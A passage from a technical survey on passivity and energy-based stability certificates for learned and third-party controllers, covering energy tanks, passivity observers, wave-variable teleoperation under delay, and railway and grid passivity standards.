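hold however quickly the gains change below those limits. V1 + 5·V2 then falls whenever an output is nonzero. Neither owner needs to know what or when the other is learning. They only have to prove their own bound for the controller as it changes, not just for each setting.

The connections may also change. *Dissipativity and L2 Stability of Large-Scale Networks with Changing Interconnections* (Jang and Bridgeman, 2025) shows that a network keeps a finite gain under arbitrary switching if the matrix condition holds strictly for every possible connection matrix M, with the same supply rates throughout. The sum of the subsystems' storage functions works for every configuration, which avoids a search for a common function for the whole network. The proof assumes fixed subsystems, but it adds up their inequalities at each moment, so the argument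 also covers learning subsystems if their supply rates remain valid.

Several controllers can also share one robot. In *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) treat each controller as a spring and damper with its own changing stiffness, and require its damping to offset its own extra term. The sum of the controllers is then passive, and no controller has to account for what the others do. *Cooperative Robot Control and Concurrent Synchronization of Lagrangian Systems* (2007) proves that robots can synchronise while they all adapt to unknown parameters, provided their coupling gains meet a stated condition.

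### What the counterpart must be told

An update that stays within a bound already proved for changing parameters needs no announcement. Otherwise, the information depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the counterpart's owner needs |
|---|---|
| A gain or passivity index gets worse | The new value, before the update takes effect |
| The stored energy jumps | An upper limit on the jump, and on the total over all updates |
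| The permitted inputs or states change | The new limits, and when they start to apply |
| The steady output changes | The new operating point, if the counterpart's certificate covers only the old one |

The owner does not need the new weights or the formula for V, but the order of updates can matter. Suppose two owners agree to change their gains from 2 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 1.5. Both pairs satisfy the small-gain condition, but if the second owner switches first, the product of the gains is temporarily 3, above the limit of 1. So the first owner must switch and confirm the change before the second owner switches.

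Even an improved contract may not apply immediately. In the earlier example, a supplier reduced a lag's gain from 0.4 to 0.3 and replaced the limits |u2| ≤ 10 and |y2| ≤ 4 with |u2| ≤ 12 and |y2| ≤ 3.6. If y2 is 4 when the update arrives, the new guarantee does not yet hold. The buyer has to keep the input within the old limit of 10 for about 0.5 time units, until the output has fallen to 3.6, before using the wider range.

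## Energy tanks and passivity observers: enforcing passivity at runtime

An engineer can also leave a controller uncertified and put a small supervisory program between it and the rest of the loop. The program tracks the energy that crosses the connection and overrides the controller when the energy budget runs out. Because the program uses only the signals at the connection, it works without access to the controller's code and remains valid when that code is updated.

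### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a number T that the program treats as stored energy. Let w be the torque that the controller requests at a robot's joint and q the angle of the joint. If the torque stays constant between samples, the motor puts exactly w_k·(q_{k+1} − q_k) of energy into the robot during interval k. The program subtracts this amount from the tank:

T_{k+1} = min( T_max, T_k − w_k·(q_{k+1} − q_k) )

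When the motor brakes the joint, the product of torque and velocity is negative and the tank refills, up to the limit T_max. When the tank's stored energy T reaches a lower limit T_min, the program sets the torque to zero or scales it down to what the remaining energy allows.

Let E be the robot's mechanical energy and T the energy stored in the tank. The motor adds to E at most what the tank loses, and friction only reduces E, so E + T can rise only through energy that enters at the robot's contact with its surroundings. This makes the robot passive at the contact, with E + T as its storage function, whatever the controller does.

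T_min must be above zero because the program can determine how much energy an interval used only after it ends. If the program runs 50 times per second, a joint that delivers 20 W uses 0.4 J between updates, so the tank must hold at least that much in reserve.

The earlier spring created 0.5 J per cycle, because the controller raised its stiffness from 100 to 200 N/m while someone held it stretched by 0.1 m. Suppose the program counts the spring's energy as part of the robot's and charges the tank for every increase in stiffness. With 1 J at the start and T_min = 0.1 J, the cycles go as follows:

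| Cycle | Tank before | Energy requested | Increase allowed | Tank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 J | 0.5 J | 100 N/m | 0.5 J |
| 2 | 0.5 J | 0.5 J | 80 N/m | 0.1 J |
| 3 | 0.1 J | 0.5 J | None | 0.1 J |

The spring creates 0.9 J in total, however often the cycle repeats. A program that blocks actions instead of scaling them would have prevented the second increase. Many designs also refill the tank with the energy that the robot's damping removes, which makes later increases possible.

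### A tank around an opaque neural controller

The same accounting works when the connection carries messages instead of forces. The tank gains u·y per unit of time, and the program scales y towards zero whenever T would otherwise become negative.

Take the neural controller with the hidden threshold, which looks like 0.5·u in every test within ±2 but gives out energy when the input exceeds 2.5. In negative feedback with a lag of gain 2, it makes the state x grow without limit from any starting value beyond 3.33. Now add a tank that starts with 1 unit of energy. From x = 3.5, the controller gives out about 7 units per time unit, so the tank is empty after 0.14 time units, when x has reached 3.58. The program then holds the output at zero, and x decays. Below 2.5 the controller absorbs energy again, and the program lets its output through. The lag's storage function is x²/4, and without an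 upper limit on the tank

d(x²/4 + T)/dt = −x²/2

The state therefore returns to zero from every starting value, although nobody had to find the threshold.

### Passivity observers

Haptic interfaces are devices that let a user feel virtual objects through motor forces. For these, Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, introduced a passivity observer, which measures energy flow in real time, and a passivity controller, which acts when the observer's value turns negative. Let v_k be the speed at which the user moves the device, f_k the force with which it resists, and Δt the sample time. The energy that the device has received is

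W_n = Δt·Σ f_k·v_k

A passive device that starts with an empty store can never have a negative W_n. If the sum does become negative, the passivity controller adds a damping force α·v_n, with

α = −W_n / (Δt·v_n²)

This damping absorbs exactly the missing energy in one interval, and the sum returns to zero.

The observer resembles an energy tank that starts empty, except that it corrects a passivity violation after the violation has begun. The correction can be abrupt, especially at low speed. With a deficit of 0.001 J and a sample time of 1 ms, the extra force is 10 N at 0.1 m/s but 100 N at 0.01 m/s. Mühlbauer and colleagues name force jitter as one drawback of the method and position drift as the alternative.

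Without an upper limit, the energy sum can also build up a large surplus. A user who puts 5 J into a virtual fluid by stirring it could get all 5 J back at once before the observer intervened. Ware, Ye and colleagues, in *Experimental Studies on Improving Safety in Haptic and Teleoperation Systems*, monitor power instead, which needs no integration and reduces problems with resets and lost data. But power alone does not distinguish a device that creates energy from a spring returning stored energy.

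### Learned policies behind a tank

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) put an energy tank between such a policy and a simulated robot's motors. Their tank cannot refill. To choose its starting level, they run the policy 100 times without the tank's energy limit and record the most energy any run uses, which they call the task energy.

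One experiment added an energy tank to a published policy that controls a seven-joint arm to open a door. When an outside force disturbed the arm, the policy's energy use had no limit without the tank. With the tank, energy use stopped at the task energy, and the policy didn't need retraining. The test shows that the limit works, but it doesn't show that the robot still opens the door, because the force was chosen to be strong enough to empty the tank.

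An empty tank is also a sign that something unusual has happened. If normal runs are statistically alike, the next one has a 1 in 101 chance of using more energy than any of the previous 100. This is a reason to start the tank slightly above the task energy, as Zanella and colleagues recommend.

A tank can also operate during training, but then the same action in the same visible state has different results depending on the tank's level. One remedy is to give the policy that level as an extra input. Zanella and colleagues instead end the training run when the tank empties. They allow only non-negative rewards, because the policy might otherwise learn to empty the tank to end the run early. On a pendulum that had to swing up and balance, policies trained with and without the tank reached the same reward and accuracy. Training with the tank took longer, but the resulting policy used less energy.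 During training, the policy without a tank consumed up to almost 50 times as much energy as the one with a tank.

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, added a limit on power. Their robot arm finds its way through a maze by touching the walls, and the policy chooses each movement and the arm's stiffness. In the main simulated comparison, the tank started at 6 J and the power limit was 0.5 W. With that limit, if the arm's virtual spring would deliver 2 W, for example, the program scales the torque to a quarter of its original value.

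A policy trained without energy limits completed every maze run without energy checks. When a violation ended the run, the policy consistently failed because it exceeded the power limit. With the limits enforced, it completed the maze again. Part of this improvement is automatic because enforcement prevents the violations that had counted as failures. The more useful finding is that the robot could still do the task within the limits.

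Training with energy limits made the policies use less energy, but strict limits could impair training. Policies trained with an 8 J budget succeeded in 99% of tests, while those that also had a 0.7 W power limit averaged 62%, with large differences between training runs. On the real robot, the only failure in twelve runs came from the policy trained without energy limits, which pressed too hard at a turn. This is weak evidence because that policy was used in three of the twelve runs, so a single failure would fall on it by chance a quarter of the time.

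The published enforcement rule also leaves the total energy unbounded, although the power limit still applies. When the tank is empty, the program stops the stiffness from rising, but the policy can still move the spring's rest point by up to 3 cm per action. At 1,000 N/m, one such move can add 0.45 J. The equations also add power to energy without multiplying by the time step, so they do not define exactly when the tank counts as empty.

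Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, built tanks into a real arm exoskeleton whose assisting torque comes from a learned model of the wearer's muscles. To avoid abrupt switching, the program multiplies the torque by

½·[1 − cos(π·(T − T_min)/δ)]

while T is within δ of its lower limit. In an elbow test that began with a nearly empty tank, the exoskeleton at first compensated only for its own dynamics and friction. After about 14 seconds, the wearer moved the joint in a way that refilled the tank, and assistance began. A weak patient might not manage this. The stability proof also assumes a passive wearer, whereas a wearer who keeps refilling the tank supplies energy from their muscles.

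### How much energy to allow

The guarantee is weaker when the tank starts with more energy. With an effective mass of 2 kg, a robot arm can reach 1 m/s on 1 J and 10 m/s on 100 J. A motor that delivers at most 100 W can deliver no more than 360 kJ in an hour, so a tank that starts with that much energy would make any controller formally passive for the hour without intervening. Zanella and colleagues make the same objection to tanks whose designers simply choose a high starting level.

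A small energy tank can make tracking much worse. Cao, Tang and Li (2026), in *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, simulated an exoskeleton that has to keep a knee on course during muscle spasms of 15 Nm. In one test the tank started with 0.05 J, enough to apply 15 Nm through only 0.19 degrees. The program scaled down the torque 2,441 times in 8 seconds, and the root-mean-square tracking error was 21 degrees. In the paper's main test, which had no such limit, the error was 0.2 to 0.3 degrees, while a simple spring-and-damper controller had an error of 17 degrees. The tests differed in length, but the nearly empty tank seems to have cancelled the better controller's whole advantage over the spring-and-damper controller.

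A tank can also start with enough energy and lose it gradually. In the comparison by Dinc and colleagues, the tank that ran short after 15 seconds did not regain enough energy between the jumps in stiffness. Each jump of 200 N/m takes 0.25 J from the tank if the arm is 5 cm from its target. Their own online optimisation followed the same jumps without a tank.

Zanella and colleagues measure the energy the task uses, which avoids making the tank arbitrarily large or small. However, the measured budget fits only the conditions of the measurement, so a heavier door could empty the tank even though nothing is wrong.

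### Energy released too quickly

A tank limits how much energy the controller can release, but not how fast. If 1 J leaves the tank in 10 ms, the average power is 100 W.

Mühlbauer and colleagues observed this on a real arm that a person and a program steer together. Their tank had a lower limit of 0.01 J and an upper limit of 1 J. When they switched on a virtual spring that pulls the arm towards a target, the tank contained enough energy for the full stiffness to appear at once, and the arm moved fast. Later, a person stretched the spring until the tank was empty. The program then switched the spring on and off at high frequency.

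Their own two methods keep no store of earlier energy. They limit either the spring's deflection or its stiffness so that any energy added by a stiffness change is no more than the damping removes at that moment. The table shows how much energy each approach added beyond what was entering through the connections:

| Approach | Switching on the spring | Hitting a hard surface |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Not reported | 1.75 J |
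| Energy tank | 0.036 J | 1.17 J |
| Passivity observer and controller | 0.033 J | 1.01 J |
| Mühlbauer and colleagues' methods | 0.002 J | 0.015–0.016 J |

The measurement counts a violation whenever the stored energy of the robot and springs rises faster than power comes in. But a tank may release energy it already holds, and an observer allows the device to return energy it received earlier, so their own rules may have permitted some or all of the 1.17 J and 1.01 J. The figures still measure energy that a person holding the robot might not expect.

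Working without an energy store also has a drawback. While the arm pressed against the hard surface without moving, the damping removed no energy, so the arm could not become stiffer. A stiffness increase requested at 7 seconds took effect only after the 9-second mark, when the arm moved again. To start the arm moving, Mühlbauer and colleagues gave it an initial 0.2 J, which it could use at no more than 0.3 W.

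A power limit does the same for an ordinary tank. At 0.5 W, a full 1 J tank takes at least 2 seconds to empty, which gives a person or another program time to react. The limit also slows legitimate actions, such as the stiffness increase in the spring example, which would take one second.

### Energy missing from the account

Sampling errors can hide energy that a program is supposed to detect. Suppose a program simulates a wall of stiffness 1,000 N/m and updates its force every millisecond. A user presses 1 cm into the wall and withdraws, both at 0.1 m/s. Because the force stays constant between updates, it is slightly too low on the way in and slightly too high on the way out, so the wall returns about 1 mJ more energy than it receives.

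An observer may assume that the last measured speed continues until the next sample. This is wrong when the hand reverses direction. If the hand moves 0.1 mm out of the wall at a force of 10 N, but the observer records 0.1 mm into it, the observer calculates that the wall absorbed 1 mJ when it actually released 1 mJ, an error of 2 mJ. Ryu, Kim and Hannaford (2004), in *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments*, removed the constant-speed assumption from their earlier method. The tank formula that Zanella and colleagues use avoids this assumption by using measured positions, but it needs a constant torque between samples and a position sensor at the motor.

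The motor may also deliver a different torque from the one commanded. In a more detailed simulation of the knee exoskeleton, a command limit of 60 Nm still allowed 73 Nm at the joint because the spring between motor and knee overshot. Energy accounting based on commanded torque would miss the difference. Cao and colleagues also state that their tank covers only the corrective part of the torque and leaves out the model-based part, the inner torque controller and communication delays.

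Measurement noise adds a smaller error. Even with their own methods, Mühlbauer and colleagues found violations above 0.02 W in 0.7% to 0.8% of time steps. They attribute most of these to sensor noise, for example in the filtered speed signal.

### What the supervisor certifies

If the energy accounting is accurate, the supervised side releases no more energy than it initially held plus what it has since received. This is enough when the counterpart is passive, but the supervisor does not make the counterpart passive. A person or learned agent on the other side may supply energy that refills the tank and receive it back later, possibly at a bad moment.

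If the engineer knows how far the counterpart falls short of passivity, the program can apply a stricter rule. For a connection that carries messages, it can subtract an extra ρ·|y|² from the tank per unit of time, which gives the controller an output index of ρ. It can always comply by setting y to zero. The earlier device made of two lags has an index ν of −0.125, so ρ = 0.2 would be enough to compensate. The program can enforce a gain limit the same way, by adding γ²·|u|² − |y|² to the tank instead of u·y.

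The certificate also does not guarantee that the robot will complete its task. Zanella and colleagues' program sets the torque to zero when the tank is empty, so an arm without separate gravity compensation would fall. The fall is passive because its energy comes from the arm's height. Similarly, a balancing robot topples if the program cuts off the controller that keeps it upright. Some tasks, such as walking, also need a continuous supply of energy, which Zanella and colleagues give as a reason to go beyond passive designs.

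A fallback controller that replaces the zero torque also needs to be certified. The knee exoskeleton used such a fallback when its optimiser found no solution that met all its limits. With torque limits of 20 to 40 Nm, this happened in 18% to 50% of the updates, and the fallback drove the joint into its mechanical stop at up to 8 radians per second. With a controller that used the same estimate of the patient's torque and simply clipped its output, the joint never reached the stop.

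## Wave variables and scattering: passivity under communication delay

Energy accounting at a connection works because both sides receive the same signals at the same moment. A communication network between them delays those signals. The connection itself can then generate energy, so the passivity of the two subsystems no longer proves that the loop is stable.

### How much delay two lags can tolerate

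Two lags with gain k in negative feedback are stable for every k. Now let the signals take a total time T to travel round the loop. The loop has solutions of the form e^(st) when

(s + 1)² + k²·e^(−sT) = 0

As T grows from zero, the loop becomes unstable when a root reaches the imaginary axis, where s = jω. A delay changes the phase of a sine wave but not its size, so the magnitudes require 1 + ω² = k², or ω = √(k² − 1). The minus sign supplies half a cycle of phase shift and the two lags supply 2·arctan ω. The delay has to supply the rest:

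T = (π − 2·arctan ω)/ω

For k = 2, ω is √3 and the lags shift the phase by 120 degrees. The remaining 60 degrees take π/(3√3), or about 0.60 time units. With a delay of 1, the oscillations grow at a rate of about 0.18. Stronger lags tolerate much less delay:

| Gain k of each lag | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest round-trip delay | 4.98 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

If k is below 1, no ω satisfies the magnitude condition, so no delay makes the loop unstable. The small-gain theorem gives the same answer, because a constant delay leaves the total squared size of a signal unchanged. The delay's gain is therefore one, and the product around the loop is still k².

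The passivity proof fails because it needs −y2·y1 and y1·y2 to cancel at every moment. With half the delay in each direction, the sum is

−y2(t − T/2)·y1(t) + y1(t − T/2)·y2(t)

which is generally not zero. At k = 2 and T = 0.60, where both outputs oscillate with a constant amplitude A, the connection supplies an average of ½A² per time unit. This is exactly what the two lags lose.

The problem is familiar from teleoperation, in which a person moves a handle, a distant robot copies the motion, and the handle reproduces the forces on the robot. *Telerobotic system*, a patent by Slotine and Niemeyer, describes what happens when communication is delayed by a second. The robot touches an object, but the operator feels nothing yet and keeps pushing. When the large force finally reaches the handle, it throws the handle back, the robot copies that motion a second later, and the swings grow. Delays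 can cause similar trouble without a network, for example when they come from the computation time inside a grid converter.

### Sending waves instead of force and velocity

Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, used scattering theory to design a control law that is stable for any constant delay, and tried it on a single-axis hand controller. Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, introduced an equivalent formulation based on wave variables. This formulation was the subject of Niemeyer's thesis, *Using wave variables in time delayed force reflecting teleoperation* (1996).

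Let v be the velocity and F the force at one end of the link, with F·v counted as power flowing towards the robot. The scattering transformation replaces them with an outgoing wave p and a returning wave r:

p = (b·v + F)/√(2b),  r = (b·v − F)/√(2b)

The positive constant b is the wave impedance. Squaring and subtracting gives

F·v = ½p² − ½r²

so the power is the difference between what the outgoing wave carries and what the returning wave brings back.

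Let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the operator's end and the robot's end. The network delivers p2(t) = p1(t − T1) and r1(t) = r2(t − T2). The net power that enters the link is then

F1·v1 − F2·v2 = ½[p1(t)² − p1(t − T1)²] + ½[r2(t)² − r2(t − T2)²]

This is the rate of change of

E = ½∫p1² dτ + ½∫r2² dτ

with the integrals taken over the last T1 and T2 time units. E is the energy in transit. It is never negative, so it is a storage function, and the link is passive for any constant delays, even unknown ones. It neither creates nor destroys energy.

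For the two lags, y1 serves as the velocity and y2 as the force. With b = 1, the first lag receives u1 = √2·r1 − y1 and sends p1 = √2·y1 − r1. The second receives u2 = √2·p2 − y2 and sends r2 = p2 − √2·y2. The total x1²/(2k) + x2²/(2k) + E falls at the rate (y1² + y2²)/k, so both states return to zero for every k and every constant delay. Constant signals settle at the same values as in a loop without delay.

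### Passivity as a gain of at most one

The same transformation connects passivity with small gain. For a subsystem with input u and output y, and with b = 1, the incoming wave is (u + y)/√2 and the outgoing wave is (u − y)/√2. Half the difference of their squares is u·y. A passive subsystem that starts with no stored energy therefore sends out no more total wave energy than it has received, so its gain from incoming to outgoing wave is at most one. Conversely, a subsystem whose gain from incoming to outgoing wave is at most one is passive.

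Huang and colleagues write the condition for a linear subsystem with frequency response G as |(1 − G)/(1 + G)| ≤ 1 at every frequency. For a lag with k = 2, this ratio is 1/3 for constant signals and approaches 1 at high frequencies. For the device made of two lags in series, the ratio is 1.26 at ω = 2, where the device gives out energy.

A delay also has a gain of one, so only wave gain matters and phase lag does no harm, as Niemeyer (2016) explains in *Telerobotics*. However, the network must transmit the waves themselves. If a loop sends raw force and velocity, rewriting its equations in wave variables does not stabilise it, because in those variables the delayed connection amplifies some signals.

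*Early-Terminable Energy-Safe Iterative Coupling for Parallel Simulation of Partitioned Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) uses the equivalence outside teleoperation, to join separately simulated parts of a physical system. In wave coordinates, a lossless connection becomes an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the total size of the waves.

### Varying delays and lost packets

The proof requires constant delays. *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay* (Lozano, Chopra and Spong) showed that a growing delay stretches the wave in time, so the same amplitude arrives for longer. This multiplies the wave's energy by 1/(1 − dT/dt), where T is the delay. If the delay grows by 0.2 seconds per second, the link delivers 25% more energy than it received. A shrinking delay removes energy, which preserves passivity.

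Their repair multiplies each arriving wave by a gain f with f² ≤ 1 − dT/dt, where T is the delay. This requires a limit on how fast the delay grows, but not on the delay itself. In their simulation of a robot touching a wall under a steadily growing delay, the forces diverged without this gain and stayed bounded with it.

The repair makes the link less accurate. For a growth rate of 0.2, f is 0.89. A robot moving freely at a steady speed is then about 0.6% slower than the handle, and the operator feels a drag of b/9 times the handle's speed. Lozano and colleagues say that a constant gain set for the worst case is overly conservative, and suggest adjusting the gain to the measured delay.

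When a packet is lost, the receiver must substitute a value for it. Repeating the last value can create energy, because the real wave may have dropped to zero. Substituting zero can only remove energy, so the link stays passive. Bakhshi, Talebi and colleagues (2017) based their stability proof on this property in *Stability and Transparency Analysis of a Bilateral Teleoperation*. They assumed periodic losses, but the energy argument holds for any pattern. In their simulations at 2% and 5% loss, the system remained stable but tracked position less accurately as losses rose. They also cite a method that buffers and interpolates the waves to reduce this error while preserving passivity.

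Niemeyer describes another approach, which sends energy separately from data. Each end keeps an energy tank, and a packet can transfer a stated amount from one tank to the other. The sender deducts the amount before sending and the receiver adds it on arrival, so a delayed or lost packet can't create energy. The data can then take any form, and the controller can use them in any way that stays within its energy budget. Like passivity observers, this method intervenes only when necessary.

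### Reflections, drift and transparency

Waves can reflect back and forth between the two ends. If the robot pushes against a damper of strength D, it returns the fraction (b − D)/(b + D) of the arriving wave. A free robot without inertia returns the whole wave, a rigid wall returns it with the opposite sign, and only D = b returns nothing. In the example of two lags with k = 2 and b = 1, the loop is stable. A constant signal keeps one ninth of its size after each round trip, but a ripple with ω = 10 keeps 93%, so fast ripples take many trips to die out.

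The usual fix for wave reflections is to match the impedance at each end to the wave impedance b by adding damping or adjusting the local controller. The ends then absorb arriving waves instead of reflecting them, but the operator may feel the extra damping.

Mudhangulla, Rajarajan and Anubi (2024), in *Passive Stability and Adaptive Control of Teleoperated System using Wave Variables*, found that convergence was still slow and oscillating at long delays after they matched the impedance. They added two predictors to a remotely driven model car. One, a Smith predictor, uses a model of the car to estimate the returning wave before it arrives, and the other extrapolates the driver's motion. Their passivity proof covers the link without the predictors. A wrong prediction can add energy, and Slotine and Niemeyer note that a Smith predictor is not passive.

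Position drift arises because the waves carry velocity and force but not position. If the handle and robot start misaligned, or lost packets create an offset, nothing in the waves corrects it. One fix is to send the integral of each wave as well. Bakhshi and colleagues instead replace the velocity v with v + λ·x, where x is the position and λ a positive constant. Their proof that the two positions converge assumes that the operator and environment are passive with respect to this mixed signal. A free mass fails this condition even though it is passive from force to velocity. A mass M with damping D meets it only if D ≥ λ·M.

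Transparency measures how closely what the operator feels matches the robot's surroundings. Before any wave returns, the handle feels like a damper with coefficient b. With b = 20 N·s/m, moving it at 0.5 m/s takes 10 N even if the robot has touched nothing. A smaller b makes free motion easier but weakens the contact forces. Niemeyer suggests a low b when contact is unlikely and a high b when it is imminent.

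Passivity itself also limits transparency. Niemeyer points out that a passive system cannot hide the robot's inertia from the operator, because the system would then have to supply the energy that accelerates the robot. The Llewellyn criterion is less strict. It requires the link and robots as a whole to be stable when connected between any two passive counterparts, so some parts can be active if others compensate.

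### Learned components in delayed loops

A learned component can sit outside the wave link or replace it. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, Ding and Eskandarian (2026) keep the link and add a small neural network on the vehicle that estimates disturbances such as wind and slope and corrects the throttle and steering. Because the neural network is outside the link, it cannot affect the link's passivity. In simulations at 60 km/h, raising the delay from about 60 to 500 milliseconds increased the largest speed error after a disturbance from 1.6 to 2.6 km/h. They also tested the method on a one-tenth-scale vehicle over a 4G network.

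The passivity proof holds for constant delays, but the tests used random ones. The paper's storage function does not account for the energy that a growing delay adds, and the design does not include the gain f. The bound on the tracking error also assumes a passive driver, bounded commands and a network that can represent the disturbances exactly. One of the two wave channels pairs steering rate with the vehicle's heading. Their product is not power, so there is no physical reason to expect a driver to be passive in that channel.

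*Beyond Wave Variables* (Mitiche, Ferguene and Oussalah, December 2025) replaces the wave transformation with three learned models and a fourth, built from decision trees, that combines their predictions. The models learn to turn noisy, delayed signals into the clean signals of a simulated wave-variable system. On held-out data, they explained more than 99% of the variance in both outputs.

The paper describes stability as formally verified but offers only tests. The evidence for passivity is that the output was no larger than the input in all 29,948 test samples. Proving this for every signal would establish passivity only in wave coordinates. In other coordinates, for example, y = −0.5·u always passes the test but always gives out energy.

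The paper also estimates a Lipschitz constant of 0.4467 from pairs of test points. This appears to be the average of the values for the two outputs, 0.860 and 0.033. The true constant cannot be finite, because a decision tree's output jumps at its thresholds. Both tests cover only the fourth model, not the three that supply its inputs. The ensemble also ran on recorded simulation data instead of in a live loop.

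The passivity proof still holds with a learned component if the component acts on the waves and has a proven gain of at most one. Slotine and Niemeyer placed filters in the wave path this way. A recurrent equilibrium network with a built-in gain bound of 1 would also qualify and could be trained to reduce noise. The communication delay must still be constant or corrected by f.

Attarzadeh, Ghaemifar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Gain Tuning in Control of Teleoperation Manipulators*, use no waves. Instead, a virtual spring and dampers connect the two robots, and a learned policy changes the remote robot's stiffness and damping during operation. For fixed gains, a method of this kind can have a proof if there is enough damping. Niemeyer gives the condition for equal gains and constant delays:

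B > ½·T_max·K

where B is the damping at each end, K the stiffness and T_max the longest round-trip delay. With K = 100 N/m and a round trip of 0.6 seconds, each end needs more than 30 N·s/m.

The July 2026 paper has a similar condition for varying delays. With its values for the local robot and delays of up to 1 second each way, the remote damping must exceed 2.5 times the remote stiffness at every moment. The proof assumes that the policy satisfies this condition, but the network described in the paper guarantees only that the gains are positive. A program could enforce the condition by raising the damping whenever necessary.

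That would not complete the proof, because the paper also claims that the gains may change arbitrarily fast. Its storage function includes a spring with constant stiffness, whose terms cancel the controller's only if the remote stiffness is also constant. Otherwise, a remaining term can add energy, as when a controller stiffens a stretched spring. The simulation tested the learned policy but did not certify it. Tracking errors were small over 40 seconds of free motion, with no contact and no fixed-gain controller for comparison.

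### Both ends have to use the same transformation

An engineer cannot install a wave link alone, because both ends must use wave variables. If a third-party supplier will not change its interface from raw force and velocity, the engineer needs another method, such as the damping rule, which requires a limit on the delay and enough damping at both ends.

A supplier that agrees can still get the details wrong. If the two ends use different values of b, the link remains passive but scales velocity and force. With b = 20 at the handle and b = 5 at the robot, the robot moves twice as fast as the handle and exerts half the force. Decoding arriving waves correctly but leaving out the division by √(2b) when sending is more dangerous. With b = 20, the returning waves are then 6.3 times too large and carry 40 times the intended energy.

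*Passivity-Based Control of Human-Robotic Networks* (Yamauchi, Atman and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem in a network of robots by using the same constant b at both ends of every link. It proves that the robots gather at the operator's chosen position despite constant delays, if the operator is strictly passive. Separate suppliers would have to write the formulas, signs, units, b and the rule for lost packets into their contract.

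The engineer can check part of this from one end. If the supplier's side starts with no stored energy and follows the rules, the total energy of the returning waves cannot exceed that of the waves sent, whatever the delay. An energy tank that tracks wave energy can enforce this limit, making everything beyond the engineer's terminal appear passive, including the network and the opaque counterpart. The tank does not protect the supplier's side, which needs its own check on the waves it receives.

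## Passivity rules for third-party converters on the power grid

The operator of a power grid can require a certificate before a converter is connected, whereas a wave link works only with cooperation from both ends. Railways and some grid operators already require passivity for connection. Because the equipment comes from many makers who keep their control software private, these rules are the main practical case of compositional certificates for opaque subsystems.

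### Converters with private software

A converter links a battery, solar panel or other direct-current device to the grid through electronic switches. Software operates the switches thousands of times per second to shape the converter's output voltage, so the converter's response to a disturbance depends largely on that software.

In *Grid Forming Functional Specifications for BPS-Connected Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2023), NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, distinguishes two kinds of converter control by what they hold steady in the first few cycles after a disturbance. A grid-following converter holds its output current steady and tracks the angle of the grid's voltage, usually with a phase-locked loop (PLL). A grid-forming converter holds its internal voltage steady and lets the current change.

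Planners need accurate models of converters to study how they interact. *UNIFI Specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2024), written by the UNIFI Consortium of US laboratories, universities, manufacturers and utilities, reports that manufacturers are reluctant to supply these models because their control algorithms are valuable intellectual property. Manufacturers can instead provide a compiled model, which runs in a simulator without revealing its code. Even a complete set of models would soon be out of date, because scores of manufacturers send software updates wirelessly to millions of devices.

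### How a converter feeds a resonance

A converter's admittance is the response of its current to a change in voltage at each frequency. The real part of the admittance is the conductance. The converter absorbs energy from oscillations at frequencies where the conductance is positive, as a resistor does, and adds energy to them where it is negative.

Suppose the grid at the connection point behaves like an inductance L of 10 mH, a capacitance C of 10 μF and a conductance G of 0.001 siemens, all in parallel. It resonates at about 500 Hz. Connect a converter whose conductance near that frequency is g. The voltage v then follows

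C·d²v/dt² + (G + g)·dv/dt + v/L = 0

and oscillations grow at the rate −(G + g)/(2C). With g = −0.0015, the rate is 25 per second, so the oscillation doubles about every 14 cycles. A new cable that doubled the capacitance would move the resonance to about 356 Hz, where the same converter might have a positive conductance. The converter's maker cannot know where the resonances will be, because they change whenever the operator switches a line.

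A converter that is passive at every frequency avoids this problem. The devices at a connection point share one voltage v, and the currents i flowing into them sum to zero, so the products v·i also sum to zero, as in the earlier passivity proofs. If every device and line is passive, oscillations cannot grow, and line resistance damps them. This holds for any number of converters and any grid layout.

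Here v and i are deviations from normal operation, so a battery that exports 30 MW can be passive in this sense even though it supplies energy.

### The railway standard

Railways were the first to adopt a passivity rule. Pendharkar's *Resonance stability in Electrical Railway Systems* traces it to Switzerland in the 1990s. Older locomotives controlled their motors with stepped transformers and resistances, which are passive at every frequency. When fast-switching converters replaced them, the network became unstable. Engineers responded with the input admittance criterion, which forbids resonances at frequencies where a train is not passive.

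The criterion is now part of the European standard EN 50388-2, whose Slovenian edition is SIST's *Fixed installations and rolling stock for railway applications* (2025). It requires the network's lowest resonance to lie above a limit frequency, and every train and converter to be passive at all frequencies above that limit. The December 2023 draft, contained in SIST's *Fixed installations and rolling stock for railway applications* (2024), sets the limit at 87 Hz for 16.7 Hz railways and 300 Hz for 50 Hz railways. Below the limit, trains may be active because some must cancel voltage distortions caused by older trains.

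Even passive equipment can disrupt this division. Filters on parked trains add capacitance, which lowers the network's resonance frequency and could move it below the limit. The draft therefore also caps the capacitance of new trains, at 25 nF per megawatt of installed power on 50 Hz railways.

The criterion began as an empirical rule, and Pendharkar proved a version of it in 2013. His condition allows a train a negative conductance of up to

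k·a/(a² + ω²)

where k and a are constants fitted to the train's measured admittance. After rearrangement, the condition on the network is that its own conductance must exceed this amount at every frequency. For the metro train in his example, the allowance at 400 Hz is about a fifth of that at 150 Hz. However, n trains together may have n times the negative conductance, so the network's owner has to know how many trains will run. Trains that are fully passive above the limit make this count unnecessary in that range.

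### Rules for public grids

EN 50388-2 excludes public three-phase networks, which have their own rules. Huang and colleagues summarise three of them:

| Source | Where a grid-forming converter should be passive | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NERC | 0–300 Hz | Recommendation |
| UNIFI | About 4–40 Hz, with low gain from 10 to 40 Hz | Voluntary specification |
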